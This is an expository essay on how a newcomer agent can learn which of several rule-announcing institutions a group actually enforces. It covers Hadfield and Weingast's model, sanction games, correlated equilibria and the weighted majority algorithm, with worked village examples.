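# Learning which normative institutions to trust among agents with fixed norms

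## Norms, institutions and the newcomer's problem

Research on norm learning concerns how an artificial agent that joins an established group can learn what the group accepts and what it punishes. For example, two chiefs address the people of a farming village each morning. Chief A recommends apples and Chief B recommends plums, with equal confidence. The villagers then go out to harvest, and they criticise anyone who brings back the wrong crop. A newcomer does not know which crop is wrong, and there is no written rule to consult. The newcomer can only watch who gets criticised and infer which chief's recommendations the village enforces. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) simulates a village of this kind, and the terms below match those used in that paper.

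A *norm* is a rule that sorts behaviour into acceptable and punishable and that the members of a group enforce on one another. A shared habit is not a norm if nobody enforces it, as when every villager wears a straw hat but nobody minds a bare head. Nor is a physical obstacle, which makes an action impossible rather than punishable. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test environment where a newcomer must infer a hidden rule, keeps norms and obstacles apart by leaving every forbidden move possible and punishing it afterwards. Permissions are also norms, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule leaving people free to choose their books is as much a norm as a ban on blasphemous ones.

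A *sanction* is a cost that group members impose on someone for behaviour they judge unacceptable, from a sharp word to exclusion. In daily life people mostly use gossip, exclusion and confrontation, according to the classification adopted in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. A newcomer learns little from gossip, which happens out of earshot, or from exclusion, which often comes without an explanation. The simulated villagers, by contrast, name the offending crop, and sometimes the chief whose guidance the offender ignored.

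Scolding the plum-picker is *third-party punishment* when the person scolding lost nothing when the plums were picked. If the newcomer had trampled the neighbour's beds, the neighbour's anger might have been plain retaliation. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) distinguish the two by the standard the punisher applies. Someone who retaliates goes by a private sense of right and wrong, while a third-party punisher goes by a classification that the group shares. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that some theorists treat third-party punishment as part of the definition of a social norm. Researchers disagree about how often people engage in it outside economic games in the laboratory.

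The two chiefs are *classification institutions*, public sources that declare which actions are acceptable and which are punishable. In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025), Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar whose model with Barry Weingast underlies much of this work, traces such institutions from elders and chieftains to parliaments and juries. Even talk around a fire counts as an institution once it settles into a pattern that people can predict. Declaring what is punishable is separate from enforcing it, and the chiefs in the village have no police.

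The *authoritative institution* is the one whose declarations the group follows and enforces. A chief with the larger house and the older title may still not be authoritative. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) says that a source is authoritative only because it is common knowledge among the members that everyone else will look to it when deciding what to punish. A village may also have no authoritative chief, as when everyone picks bananas and scolds anyone who listens to either chief. In a simulation, the established villagers are the *background agents*, whose behaviour the designer has fixed, and the *newcomer* is the learning agent under test, called the foreground or focal agent in some papers.

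### What it means to trust a chief

Here, an agent's trust in an institution is the weight it gives the institution's declarations when predicting what the group will sanction. Suppose the newcomer has seen ten scoldings on days when the chiefs disagreed, and in nine of them the offender had gone against Chief A. The newcomer should then give Chief A's announcements a high weight and Chief B's a low one. Days when both chiefs recommend apples don't help the newcomer compare them, because a scolding for plums fits both chiefs' announcements equally well.

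That weight does not depend on whether Chief A is wise or gained the office fairly. A visitor who learns that a town tows cars from the north side of the street has learned what the town enforces, and may still think the rule idiotic. Hadfield told Patel that her approach is positive in the economist's sense, meaning that it describes what holds groups together without assuming that their norms are good.

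### The two-crop game

A small game shows why a village might stick to one crop even if another would earn more. Two villagers each choose to grow apples or plums without knowing the other's choice. The only buyer buys only full cartloads of a single fruit and pays more for plums. In each cell, the first number is Villager 1's earnings and the second is Villager 2's.

| | Villager 2 picks apples | Villager 2 picks plums |
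|---|---|---|
| **Villager 1 picks apples** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Villager 1 picks plums** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing alone. If both pick apples, a villager who switches to plums falls from 2 to 0, so apples-apples is an equilibrium. So is plums-plums, where a villager who switches alone falls from 3 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each villager picks at random, apples with probability 3/5 and plums with probability 2/5. Each then earns only 1.2 on average, because their harvests often fail to match.

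*Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which of these self-sustaining patterns a group settles on. The payoff table alone doesn't determine this. A newcomer who picks plums because 3 is more than 2 will get nothing in a village that has settled on apples. The newcomer needs to estimate *q*, the probability that the other villager picks apples. Picking apples gives an average payoff of 2*q* and picking plums gives 3(1 − *q*), so apples are the better choice whenever *q* is above 0.6.

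A chief's announcement matters because it changes *q*. A newcomer who trusts Chief A enough will put *q* well above 0.6 after hearing "apples", even if they agree with Chief B that plums would give everyone a higher payoff. When all the villagers reason this way about a common source, and none would do better by ignoring it while the rest follow, game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

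In this game players benefit directly from matching each other, which is often not the case elsewhere. A villager who earns 3 from picking plums whatever the others do, and 2 from joining them in picking apples, will pick plums unless her neighbours' criticism reduces her payoff by more than 1. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* describes how different behaviours can persist side by side where conforming brings no greater payoff than doing what one prefers, and how sanctions can end that coexistence. The simulated village of Sarkar and colleagues relies entirely on sanctions to produce conformity. The researchers told their agents that the community does better when everyone harvests the same crop, but they did not model that gain, so the table above illustrates the problem rather than their simulation.

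Wynn and colleagues draw on earlier work on cultural evolution to argue that enforcement can sustain nearly any rule, however arbitrary. A newcomer therefore can't work out which crop the village requires by reasoning about soil, prices or fairness.

### Why the villagers follow a script

Researchers hard-code the background agents partly so that they know the right answer. Because they wrote the villagers' rule, they can check whether each of the newcomer's harvests matches it. With a group of real people, they would first have to work out the norm, and might get it wrong.

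The script also keeps the norm fixed. If the villagers could learn too, a newcomer who kept picking plums might win over a neighbour or two, and the village might be split by the end of the run. The experimenter could not say whether the newcomer had failed to learn the norm or had helped to change it. The newcomer would also struggle, because last week's scoldings would be evidence about a norm that had since changed.

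Background agents' norms can be fixed in several ways. Li and colleagues use scripted route-planners. Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use a suite of games for testing groups of learning agents. They trained the background agents first and kept them apart from the agents under test during training. The second version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), has a "visitor mode" in which the background agents are in the majority. One common use of this mode is to test whether a newcomer can pick up their conventions without retraining. Wynn and colleagues use language models that vary the wording of their replies from one exchange to the next but follow and enforce the same rule throughout.

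A test with a known right answer reveals little about learning if the newcomer already knew the answer. Both 2026 studies therefore invented norms that an agent would almost certainly have to learn on the spot. Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms, and Wynn and colleagues assembled 48, including a rule that speakers must replace the word "because" with "brimble".

This control limits what the experiments can show. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms that a designer imposes on agents from norms that emerge as agents observe, imitate and correct one another. The norm in a scripted village is imposed, but the newcomer must discover it as though it had emerged. Such experiments can show whether an agent reads a norm correctly, but not how the norm arose or whether it would survive the arrival of fifty newcomers. Li and colleagues list the scripted members among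 the simplifications in their test, along with norms that never change and sanctions that are always public and immediate.

### Two kinds of learner

A *reinforcement learner* starts with no concept of a village. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts a neural network to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Li and colleagues model a sanction as a fixed penalty λ, subtracted from the agent's task reward at each step that breaks the norm. They trained a new learner for each norm, for a million steps. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes a more elaborate design, in which agents also learn to predict what their group will disapprove of and are rewarded for disapproving of the same things.

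A *language-model agent* is a program built around a model trained on a vast amount of text. The program describes the situation in words, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out. In most of these experiments, the model's internal settings stay fixed while the text it receives grows to include a record of past events and perhaps a written guess at the rule. Li and colleagues gave their language-model agents 200 steps to form such a guess. Training gives an agent of this type some information about what a chief is and what a scolding means. The agent may also fall back on what villages usually do, which is a poor guide to an invented rule. A *normative module* is an added component that infers what the group enforces and adjusts the agent's actions to match.

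### Learning norms or carrying values

The interest in newcomers comes from a dispute about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in ways that people would endorse. Most current methods put values into a model during training, using either people's judgments of its answers or a written set of principles. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell say this work is worth pursuing but argue that it cannot be enough.

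Their main argument is that no employer can write a contract that covers every situation a worker will meet, so people fill the gaps by looking to the norms and laws around them. Those are incomplete too, which is why groups keep courts and chiefs. The essay imagines an AI agent that selects suppliers for a large retailer. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who is accused of unfair labour practices, or who perhaps opposed the official's re-election. The agent cannot work out from an instruction to respect the law whether an allegation is sufficient grounds, or how much notice to take of the official. The answer differs between communities and changes over time. At Hadfield's talk, someone objected that each person carries a picture of the local norms that training could extract. She agreed, but said that the picture goes out of date, and gave the example of mask-wearing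 during the COVID pandemic.

A further argument is that people follow rules in large part because others refuse to deal with those who break them. If AI agents take over a large share of buying and hiring and never refuse anyone, rule-breakers have less to lose. The three authors therefore want agents to take part in sanctioning, which goes well beyond picking the right crop.

They want agents to have *normative competence*, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. Their formal version describes a group by three unknowns: a classification *C* that labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, a scheme *σ* for how members respond to violations, and the joint behaviour *π\** that results. An agent is competent to within *ε* if, over a whole range of such groups, it falls at most *ε* short of an agent that knew all three from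 the start, so succeeding only in apple villages is not enough. Some shortfall is unavoidable wherever an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished.

Competence differs from *compliance*. The essay measures compliance by counting the punishable acts an agent commits, caught or not, beyond those the group's own pattern would contain. A newcomer that learns the apple rule but picks plums after dark is competent without being compliant.

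The other half of the agenda is a set of institutions that AI agents could consult at the speed they operate. The essay suggests adapting certificate authorities, which now vouch for the identity of websites, to vouch for an agent's conduct too. It also proposes new bodies called "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would maintain written standards and a service that answers an agent's questions as they come up. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who sits on these bodies. The essay reports no experiments. Other papers have set out related aims. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) names normatively competent agents as a research goal, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explores systems that learn from the same signals of disapproval that people learn from, with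 stress tests against coordinated attempts to mislead them.

The obvious reply is that an agent that adapts to a group's norms is only as good as those norms, and groups do enforce bad ones. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had people play a game in which every contribution to a common pot lost money for both the contributor and the group. When players could punish one another, they contributed more and the group ended up poorer. Most participants regarded not contributing as socially inappropriate, so a newcomer with perfect normative competence would have learned to contribute.

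Hadfield acknowledged to her audience that terrible values and terrible communities exist, and called them "the human problem". In her view, researchers who chose the good values themselves would be acting undemocratically, and the result would not be robust. The essay offers a partial safeguard, which is that smaller institutions sit inside larger ones that limit them. American constitutional law lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly but does not let it abuse children, and an agent that read both levels correctly would respect that limit. This protects against a bad community inside a decent country. If the outermost institution is bad, reading institutions correctly offers no protection, and any restraint has to come from values that the agent did not learn from the group.

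## Theory: how an announced rule can coordinate punishment

A chief with no police can only announce a rule. The announcement will change behaviour only if ordinary villagers make the effort to punish people who ignore it, and all punish the same acts. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) presents a model in which self-interested people do both. Hadfield and Weingast published a revised version in 2012, and Sarkar and colleagues based their account of institutions largely on that version.

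### Two bakers and a miller

The model has two buyers, one seller and no court that can enforce a contract. Suppose, for example, that two bakers each buy flour from the same miller every week. A baker pays 10 for flour that is worth 15 to her, and good flour costs the miller 6 to supply. With probability 0.2 each week, the miller gets a chance to send a given baker a useless delivery and save the 6. Everyone values next week's money at 0.9 of this week's.

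A baker who refuses to buy next week costs the miller a profit of 4, which is worth 3.6 to him today. The miller saves 6 by cheating, so one baker's boycott cannot deter him. If two bakers boycott him together, he loses 7.2 and would rather deliver good flour. In general, with price *P*, supply cost *c* and discount factor *δ*, a joint boycott by two bakers deters cheating where a single baker's boycott fails if *δP*/(1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP*/(1 + 2*δ*).

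A boycott also costs the bakers money. Even if the miller cheats at every opportunity, a baker makes 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 a week on average by buying, and nothing by staying away. Each baker therefore needs a reason to give up that 2, even in weeks when only the other baker received bad flour.

The bakers also need to agree on what counts as bad flour. Hadfield and Weingast assume that each buyer judges deliveries by a private standard that nobody else can predict. Flour that comes a day late may ruin one baker's week and make no difference to the other. The miller can't foresee what will offend each baker, so a threat to boycott whenever either feels wronged would not guide him. The bakers need a classification institution, such as a merchants' guild. Hadfield and Weingast call the public reasoning it supplies a *common logic*.

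In the 2011 version, Baker A moves first. After a bad delivery, she boycotts the miller for two weeks and names the institution whose rules she is applying. Baker B joins in the second week if she expects those rules to protect her well enough in future. If she joins, all three expect both bakers to boycott after any later breach, and the miller stops committing breaches.

How well is well enough? Let *r* be the probability that the institution would also condemn a delivery that Baker B considers wrongful. The more of her grievances the rules cover, the fewer bad deliveries she will receive, and the boycott costs her one week's trade. She gains by joining if

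*r* > [(1 − *δ*)/*δ*] × [(1 − *θ*)*V* − *P*]/(*θV*),

where *V* is the value of good flour and *θ* is the miller's chance to cheat. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is about 0.07, so she would join even if the institution recognised only one in ten of her grievances. Baker A needs a closer fit, because she gives up two weeks' trade and Baker B might not follow. If she thinks there is an even chance that Baker B will join, her own *r* must be above about 0.31. Patient people will therefore help to enforce rules that suit them rather badly, as long as the alternative is no enforcement.

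After that, each baker keeps boycotting, and gives up 2 this week, because of what the others would infer if she stopped. Circumstances change, so nobody can be sure that the rules still suit her. If she keeps buying after the miller has wronged the other baker, he and the other baker will both conclude that she no longer supports the rules. The other baker then has no reason to boycott alone, and the miller can cheat again.

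Hadfield and Weingast use this reasoning to explain several features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. The rules have to cover both bakers' circumstances, or one of them will have no reason to take part. They have to be stable, because a boycott this week shows support for next week's rules only if the rules stay the same. An open process also helps, because it lets a baker with unusual needs argue for having them recognised.

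The argument is strongest when every participant is indispensable, as both bakers are. In a village of fifty, the scolding continues if one villager keeps quiet, and her silence is weak evidence that the rule is collapsing. The model also assumes that somebody has already named an institution. Hadfield and Weingast left how people choose among several institutions for future work, so the model cannot predict whether a village with two chiefs will end up following Chief A or Chief B.

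### From a dilemma to a sanction game

Sarkar and colleagues generalize these ideas, starting with a *cooperation dilemma*. Let *S* be the joint plan that gives the group its highest total payoff. Let *u*(*S*) be what a particular villager earns when everyone follows *S*, and *u*(*d*) what she earns by switching to another plan *d* while everyone else follows *S*. She faces a dilemma if *u*(*d*) > *u*(*S*) for at least one *d*.

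Repetition is one solution. According to the *folk theorem*, a family of results about repeated games, patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain any cooperative outcome by punishing whoever departs from it. But the villagers could sustain apples or plums, and they could punish an offender for a day or a month. Each scheme works if everyone expects it, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one over another.

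In the usual folk-theorem explanation, people punish because the group also punishes those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish them, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast rejected this explanation for their bakers because they found it hard to give anyone a reason to join such a chain of punishments without assuming that the chain already existed. Every link also requires agreement about what the original offence was, which the bakers lack.

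Sarkar and colleagues make punishment explicit by attaching a second game, the *sanction game*, to the first. In the main game the villagers harvest. In the sanction game each villager chooses a classification, a rule that labels every pattern of harvesting as cooperative or not, and can impose a cost on anyone whose harvest falls on the wrong side of it. The designer sets the size of that cost. If *v* is the total cost that a villager suffers from sanctions, her payoff in the main game changes from *u* to

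*u*′ = *u* − *v*.

If *v* is large enough for uncooperative harvests and small enough for cooperative ones, cooperating becomes the better choice. But the sanction game also has many equilibria, so the villagers still face the folk theorem's difficulty. They now have to agree on what to criticise instead of what to harvest.

### Five villagers and one favourite crop

An invented example shows why that agreement matters. Five villagers are supposed to pick apples, because the village gets a better price if everyone picks the same crop. One of them prefers plums. She gains 1 by picking plums, but the other four together lose more than 1, so this is a cooperation dilemma. She loses 0.5 for each criticism she receives. Each of the other four criticises exactly one of the two crops, so the total amount of criticism the village is prepared to give is fixed.

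| Peers who criticise plums | Peers who criticise apples | Her payoff from plums | Her payoff from apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 |

When all four peers punish picking plums, she ends up 1 worse off with plums than with unpunished apples. One dissenter is enough to make her indifferent between the two. When the peers split two against two, she is criticised whichever fruit she picks, so she picks her favourite. The villagers in the bottom row are as willing to punish as those in the top row, but their punishment doesn't deter her.

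Sarkar and colleagues would call the sanctions in the top row "dilemma resolving". Their formal definition is weaker than the name suggests. It requires only that *there is* some deviation *d* with *u*(*d*) > *u*(*S*) and *u*′(*d*) < *u*′(*S*), so sanctions can satisfy it by deterring a single tempting deviation, even if others remain tempting. Suppose that the villager would also gain 0.8 by picking peaches, and that her peers criticise her only for picking plums. Picking plums now gives her −1, which satisfies the definition, but she still deviates by picking peaches.

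To resolve the dilemma, sanctions must make *every* deviation unattractive for every villager: *u*′(*d*) ≤ *u*′(*S*) for all *d*. The researchers seem to have meant something like this, since they write that sanctions should offset the incentive to deviate. The slip does not affect their simulation with an authoritative chief, where the established villagers criticise anyone who fails to pick the announced crop.

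### The announcement as a correlated equilibrium

The four critics need a way to coordinate, and in Sarkar and colleagues' account the classification institution provides it. They say the chief's announcement implements a *correlated equilibrium* of the sanction game. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this concept in 1974 and developed it further in 1987.

In the two-crop game from the previous section, a chief could toss a coin every morning and announce "apples" or "plums" accordingly. A villager who hears "apples" expects the other villager to pick apples, so she earns 2 if she follows the announcement and nothing if she ignores it. If she hears "plums", she earns 3 for following it and nothing for ignoring it. Neither villager has any reason to disobey, and each earns 2.5 on average. Without a chief, in the equilibrium where each villager picks at random, each earns 1.2 on average.

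The standard definition makes that comparison separately for each signal. For every announcement *m* that a player might receive, and every alternative action *a*, it requires

E[payoff from following *m* | *m*] ≥ E[payoff from *a* | *m*],

where the expectation is over what the other players do, given that they follow their own signals. Whether people actually follow recommended play is a separate question, which laboratory experiments have tested.

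Sarkar and colleagues give a different condition for the sanction game. They require the expected value of *v* to be larger when a villager sanctions as the institution directs than when she uses some other classification, assuming everyone else follows the institution. But they define *v* as a cost and subtract it from payoffs when they transform the main game. Read literally, then, the condition is that following the institution must cost a villager more than ignoring it. They interpret the condition as meaning that nobody can gain by sanctioning differently, which matches the formula only if *v* is a payoff. Reversing the inequality would fix this without changing the argument.

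A less obvious problem is that their condition averages over the institution's signals. Suppose the chief announces apples on half of all mornings and plums on the rest. On apple days, a villager who criticises plum-pickers wins approval worth 3. On plum days, the apple-pickers are her in-laws, and criticising them leaves her 1 worse off. Criticising the wrong people leaves her 5 worse off on any day, and staying silent gives her 0. If she always obeys the chief, she averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1. That is better than always staying silent, always criticising plum-pickers (an average of −1) or always criticising apple-pickers (−3). Obedience therefore meets the averaged condition, but she would do better to stay silent on plum days, so this is not a correlated equilibrium in the standard sense. Game theorists call the weaker pattern a *coarse* correlated equilibrium. Under it, nobody gains by ignoring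 the chief altogether, but someone may gain by ignoring the chief on certain days.

If a chief makes the same announcement every morning, there is only one signal and the two tests coincide. In the sample dialogue, Chieftain Ophilia calls for apples at 8:00 and again at 8:30. The distinction would matter for a court, whose rulings vary from case to case and whose supporters may be keener to enforce some rulings than others.

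### Which chief, which rule, and why punish

The theory does not identify which chief has authority. Sarkar and colleagues define an institutional environment as one with *at least one* institution that implements a correlated equilibrium, so there can be two. If all four peers in the table had enforced Chief B's call for plums, an apple-lover would have faced the same loss of 1 for disobeying. Either chief could therefore coordinate the village. The villagers' expectations of one another determine which one does, and an outsider can learn this only by observing them. For this, the researchers use the weighted majority algorithm, which moves weight towards the institutions that best predict criticism.

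The announced rule also need not be a good one. Suppose that picking apples leaves everyone 3 worse off than if they all picked plums. A lone villager who switches to plums still gains 1 and loses 2 through criticism, so she keeps picking apples along with everyone else. The evolutionary theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the general point in a 1992 paper, "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups". In their model, if people punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish, a behaviour that disadvantages the person doing it can persist whether or not it benefits the group. The players in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues behaved much like this when they punished one another into making wasteful contributions.

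The bakers have more protection than that. A baker who gains nothing from the rules can keep buying flour without punishment, so rules that harm the people who enforce them will lose those people's support. This protects only the bakers whose participation the boycott needs. If a third baker's business made no difference to the miller, the rules could leave out her grievances entirely, and the other two would have no reason to object.

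The hardest gap is the missing motive to punish. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that sanctioning burdens the person who does it, so agents need some incentive, but their formalism doesn't supply one. In the sanction game as they describe it, a villager's payoff falls when others disapprove of her harvest, but not when she criticises the wrong crop or criticises nobody. Her choice of what to sanction, which the correlated equilibrium is supposed to govern, therefore has no effect on her payoff unless the designer rewards correct sanctioning or penalises failure to do it.

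If each criticism also lowers the critic's own payoff slightly, say by 0.1, each critic has an incentive to leave the criticizing to others. With four critics, the plum-picker ends up at −1. With three, she ends up at −0.5, which still deters her as long as nobody objects to apples, so any one of the four can save 0.1 by keeping quiet. If two of them keep quiet, her payoff is the same for plums and apples.

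*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement (2020)* separates a group's classification scheme from its enforcement scheme. Its central question is whether agents are both able and motivated to punish on the group's behalf. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* builds in the motive by rewarding agents for joining in the group's disapproval. This lets researchers study how norms spread among agents that want to enforce them, but it doesn't explain why an agent built for some other purpose would want to.

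Theories of human law often take a similar shortcut. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, objected that scholars who assume a taste for fairness or for obeying the law do not explain where that taste comes from. In their own account, bakers punish out of self-interest. This is an advance, but the explanation works best for small groups in which everyone's participation matters.

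An institution can also weaken enforcement by reducing the payoff of those who punish. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) simulates institutions that punish different groups of players. When the institution punished only players who punished others, cooperation fell almost to zero, below its level with no institution. Every policy that punished defectors, alone or with other groups, kept cooperation well above the no-institution level. Cooperation still declined under all of these policies, and the best of them preserved less than a third of the initial share of cooperators. A theory that treats the villagers' willingness to punish as fixed cannot represent these effects.

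### A newcomer among fixed players

When the established villagers follow a script, the designer has settled most of these difficulties in advance. The villagers criticise and enforce Chief A's announcements because they are programmed to. Sarkar and colleagues describe the simulation as a test of equilibrium selection. That description is open to objection, because selection is a problem for several players whose choices depend on one another, and in the scripted village the group has already selected its equilibrium and the newcomer cannot change it.

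The remaining problem is one of prediction for a single agent. In the example of the five villagers, suppose the newcomer is the one who prefers plums. She knows that her four peers all enforce the same chief, but not which one. Chief A has announced apples and Chief B has announced plums. Let *w* be the probability she assigns to their enforcing Chief A. Picking plums has an expected payoff of 1 − 2*w*, and picking apples has an expected payoff of −2(1 − *w*), so apples are the better choice if *w* is above 0.75. She needs enough evidence to get past that threshold, but she doesn't need to consider what the villagers think of her or whether they might change their minds.

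The objection is correct about what the experiment can show. If the newcomer picks apples, she has identified an authority, but this is not evidence that a group of such agents could establish one. Her success also does not lead to the higher group welfare that the theory predicts, since the villagers would have behaved the same way if she had failed.

Joining an established group is arguably the common case. A new employee does not negotiate the office dress code, and a driver who moves abroad does not help choose which side of the road to drive on. Sarkar and colleagues present their focus on newcomers as a deliberate departure from earlier work, which trained agents to comply with and enforce norms set by the designer. Newcomers who read the group correctly also help keep its norm in force. In the table above, a single peer who criticises the wrong crop is enough to remove the plum-lover's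 reason to pick apples, so a village that admits newcomers needs most of them to work out quickly which chief the village follows.

A single newcomer among fixed villagers is a sensible first test. Wynn and colleagues use the same arrangement and list it among their limitations, noting that real groups may receive several newcomers at once or may still be forming their rules. If just two of the plum-lover's four peers were also newcomers, the newcomers' choices would again depend on one another. If both peers guessed that the village followed Chief B, she would face two critics whichever fruit she picked and would do best to pick plums. If both guessed Chief A, she would do best to pick apples.

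## Learning methods: scoring institutions by how well they predict criticism

A newcomer can learn which chief a village follows by scoring how well each chief's announcements predict criticism. If the village enforces Chief B's announcements and Chief B announces apples, the villagers will leave apple-pickers alone and scold everyone else. The normative module of Sarkar and colleagues computes these scores with the weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, designed for learners who have several sources of predictions and don't know which one to believe.

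### The weighted majority algorithm

Learning proceeds in rounds. In each round there is a yes-or-no question, every source answers it, the learner answers it, and then the learner finds out the truth. The literature calls the sources "experts", though they may know nothing. Here the experts are the chiefs, and the question is "Will the villagers criticise someone who picks apples?" A chief who has announced apples counts as answering no, and a chief who has announced anything else counts as answering yes. The newcomer then does the following:

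1. Before the first round, give every chief a weight of 1.
2. In each round, add up the weights of the chiefs who answer yes and of those who answer no, and predict the answer with the larger total. Break ties either way.
3. After seeing what the villagers do, multiply the weight of every chief who was wrong by a fixed number *β* between 0 and 1. Leave the other weights alone.

Suppose there are three chiefs, the village follows Chief B, and *β* is 1/2, so a wrong answer halves a chief's weight.

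| Round | Chief A | Chief B | Chief C | Newcomer's prediction for apples | What the villagers do | Weights afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apples | apples | bananas | no criticism (2 to 1) | no criticism | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| 2 | bananas | apples | bananas | criticism (1.5 to 1) | no criticism | 0.5, 1, 0.25 |
| 3 | apples | bananas | bananas | criticism (1.25 to 0.5) | criticism | 0.25, 1, 0.25 |

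The newcomer makes one mistake, in round 2, when Chiefs A and C outvote Chief B. By the end, Chief B holds two-thirds of the total weight. Chief C is right in round 3 only because he happens to agree with Chief B, but the algorithm gives him the same credit as if he were the authority.

A short argument limits how many mistakes the newcomer can make. With *n* chiefs, the total weight starts at *n*. Whenever the newcomer is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, and that part halves, so the total falls to at most three-quarters of what it was. After *M* mistakes the total is at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. Meanwhile the best chief, who has been wrong *m* times, still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be smaller than that. Putting the two together and solving for *M* gives

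*M* ≤ (*m* + log₂ *n*) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*).

With three chiefs, one of whom is never wrong, this comes to 3.8, so the newcomer can make at most three mistakes. In the example they made one. For other values of *β*, Littlestone and Warmuth prove that

*M* ≤ [log *n* + *m* log(1/*β*)] / log[2/(1 + *β*)].

Blum's proof in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* uses the version above, which adjusts the weights in every round. In Littlestone and Warmuth's main version, the learner adjusts the weights only after it makes a mistake. The same bound covers both versions. In the example, the learner would also make one mistake under the second version, and the weights would end at (0.5, 1, 0.5).

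Setting *β* to 0 turns the method into the older Halving Algorithm, which drops a source for good after one wrong answer. It would find Chief B after at most one mistake. But if a short-tempered villager scolded an apple-picker on an apple day, the newcomer would drop Chief B permanently, whereas a positive *β* would let him recover.

The bound holds for any sequence of announcements and scoldings, even one that an enemy of the newcomer has arranged. Doubling the number of chiefs adds only 2.41 to the limit. But the bound is much weaker when the villagers are erratic. If they depart from Chief B's announcements one day in five, it allows the newcomer to be wrong on 48% of days in the long run, hardly better than tossing a coin.

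It helps if the newcomer draws a chief at random, with probability proportional to weight, and adopts that chief's answer. When 51% of the weight is wrong, a newcomer who does this is wrong about half the time, while one who always goes with the heavier side is certain to be wrong. Blum shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n* when *β* is 1/2, and 1.15*m* + 4 ln *n* when *β* is 3/4. A gentler penalty works better when villagers are erratic, but the newcomer takes longer to single out a chief. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Helmbold and Warmuth later found a better formula for the weights of a learner that doesn't randomise, and *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves that the best randomised learner can expect about half as many mistakes as their bound allows.

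### From a forecast to a harvest

To decide what to harvest, the newcomer picks the crop with the least weight against it. Predicting only whether each crop will be criticized isn't always enough. If three equally trusted chiefs announce three different crops, two of them oppose each crop, so the weighted vote predicts criticism whatever the newcomer harvests. Suppose instead that the chiefs have the final weights from the table, and Chiefs A, B and C announce plums, peaches and apples. The weight against peaches is 0.5 and the weight against each of the other two is 1.25, so the newcomer picks peaches.

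How fast the newcomer learns also depends on which fruit the newcomer asks about. If the chiefs announce plums, peaches and bananas one morning, all three imply that the villagers will criticise apple-picking, so seeing that criticism doesn't change the chiefs' relative weights. Asking about peaches would help distinguish the chiefs, because only Chief B implies that the villagers won't criticise peach-picking. A newcomer who can watch several kinds of harvest on the same day should therefore score the chiefs on each.

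### Cases the scores cannot settle

If two chiefs always make the same announcement, their weights stay equal. This does no harm until the first morning they disagree, when the newcomer has no basis for choosing between them and may be criticized for the choice. If critics mentioned the chief by name, the newcomer could break the tie in advance, but the algorithm uses only whether criticism occurs, not its wording.

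A chief whose announcement never changes creates a similar difficulty. If Chief B calls for apples every day, as Chieftain Ophilia does in the sample dialogue, the newcomer can't tell whether the villagers follow Chief B or insist on apples whatever the chief says. Both explanations predict the same scoldings until Chief B announces something else.

Chiefs who copy one another can also mislead a newcomer. If nine of ten chiefs repeat the same wrong announcement while the village follows the tenth, the nine start with a combined weight of 9 against 1, and the newcomer makes four mistakes before repeated halving brings them below 1. A newcomer who knows about the copying can start each of the nine at 1/9, since Littlestone and Warmuth allow unequal starting weights. The log *n* in the bound then becomes the logarithm of the total starting weight divided by the authoritative chief's starting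 weight. Starting weights can also reflect a friend's tip. If the newcomer starts Chief B at 4 and two rivals at 1 each, and Chief B is never wrong, the limit falls from three mistakes to one. If the friend was mistaken and the village follows Chief A, the limit rises to six.

The method fails when there is only one chief and nobody follows him. Suppose he announces apples every morning and the villagers scold anyone who picks them. His weight halves each morning, so after ten mornings it is less than a thousandth of its starting value. But the newcomer predicts by comparing the weight on each side, and the chief is the only source. His side therefore always has all the weight, and the newcomer keeps picking apples.

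To reject the chief, the newcomer needs another predictor to compare him with. A good one is the rule "the villagers will criticise any crop that most of them didn't pick yesterday". If everyone picks bananas, this rule is always right, and the newcomer can make at most two mistakes before the rule outweighs the chief. An imaginary "anti-chief" who always answers the opposite would work less well, because it would steer the newcomer away from apples but approve of plums, peaches and oranges, which the villagers may also punish. Sarkar and colleagues have their agent predict the community's criticism as well as the institution's, which supplies the kind of comparison the newcomer needs.

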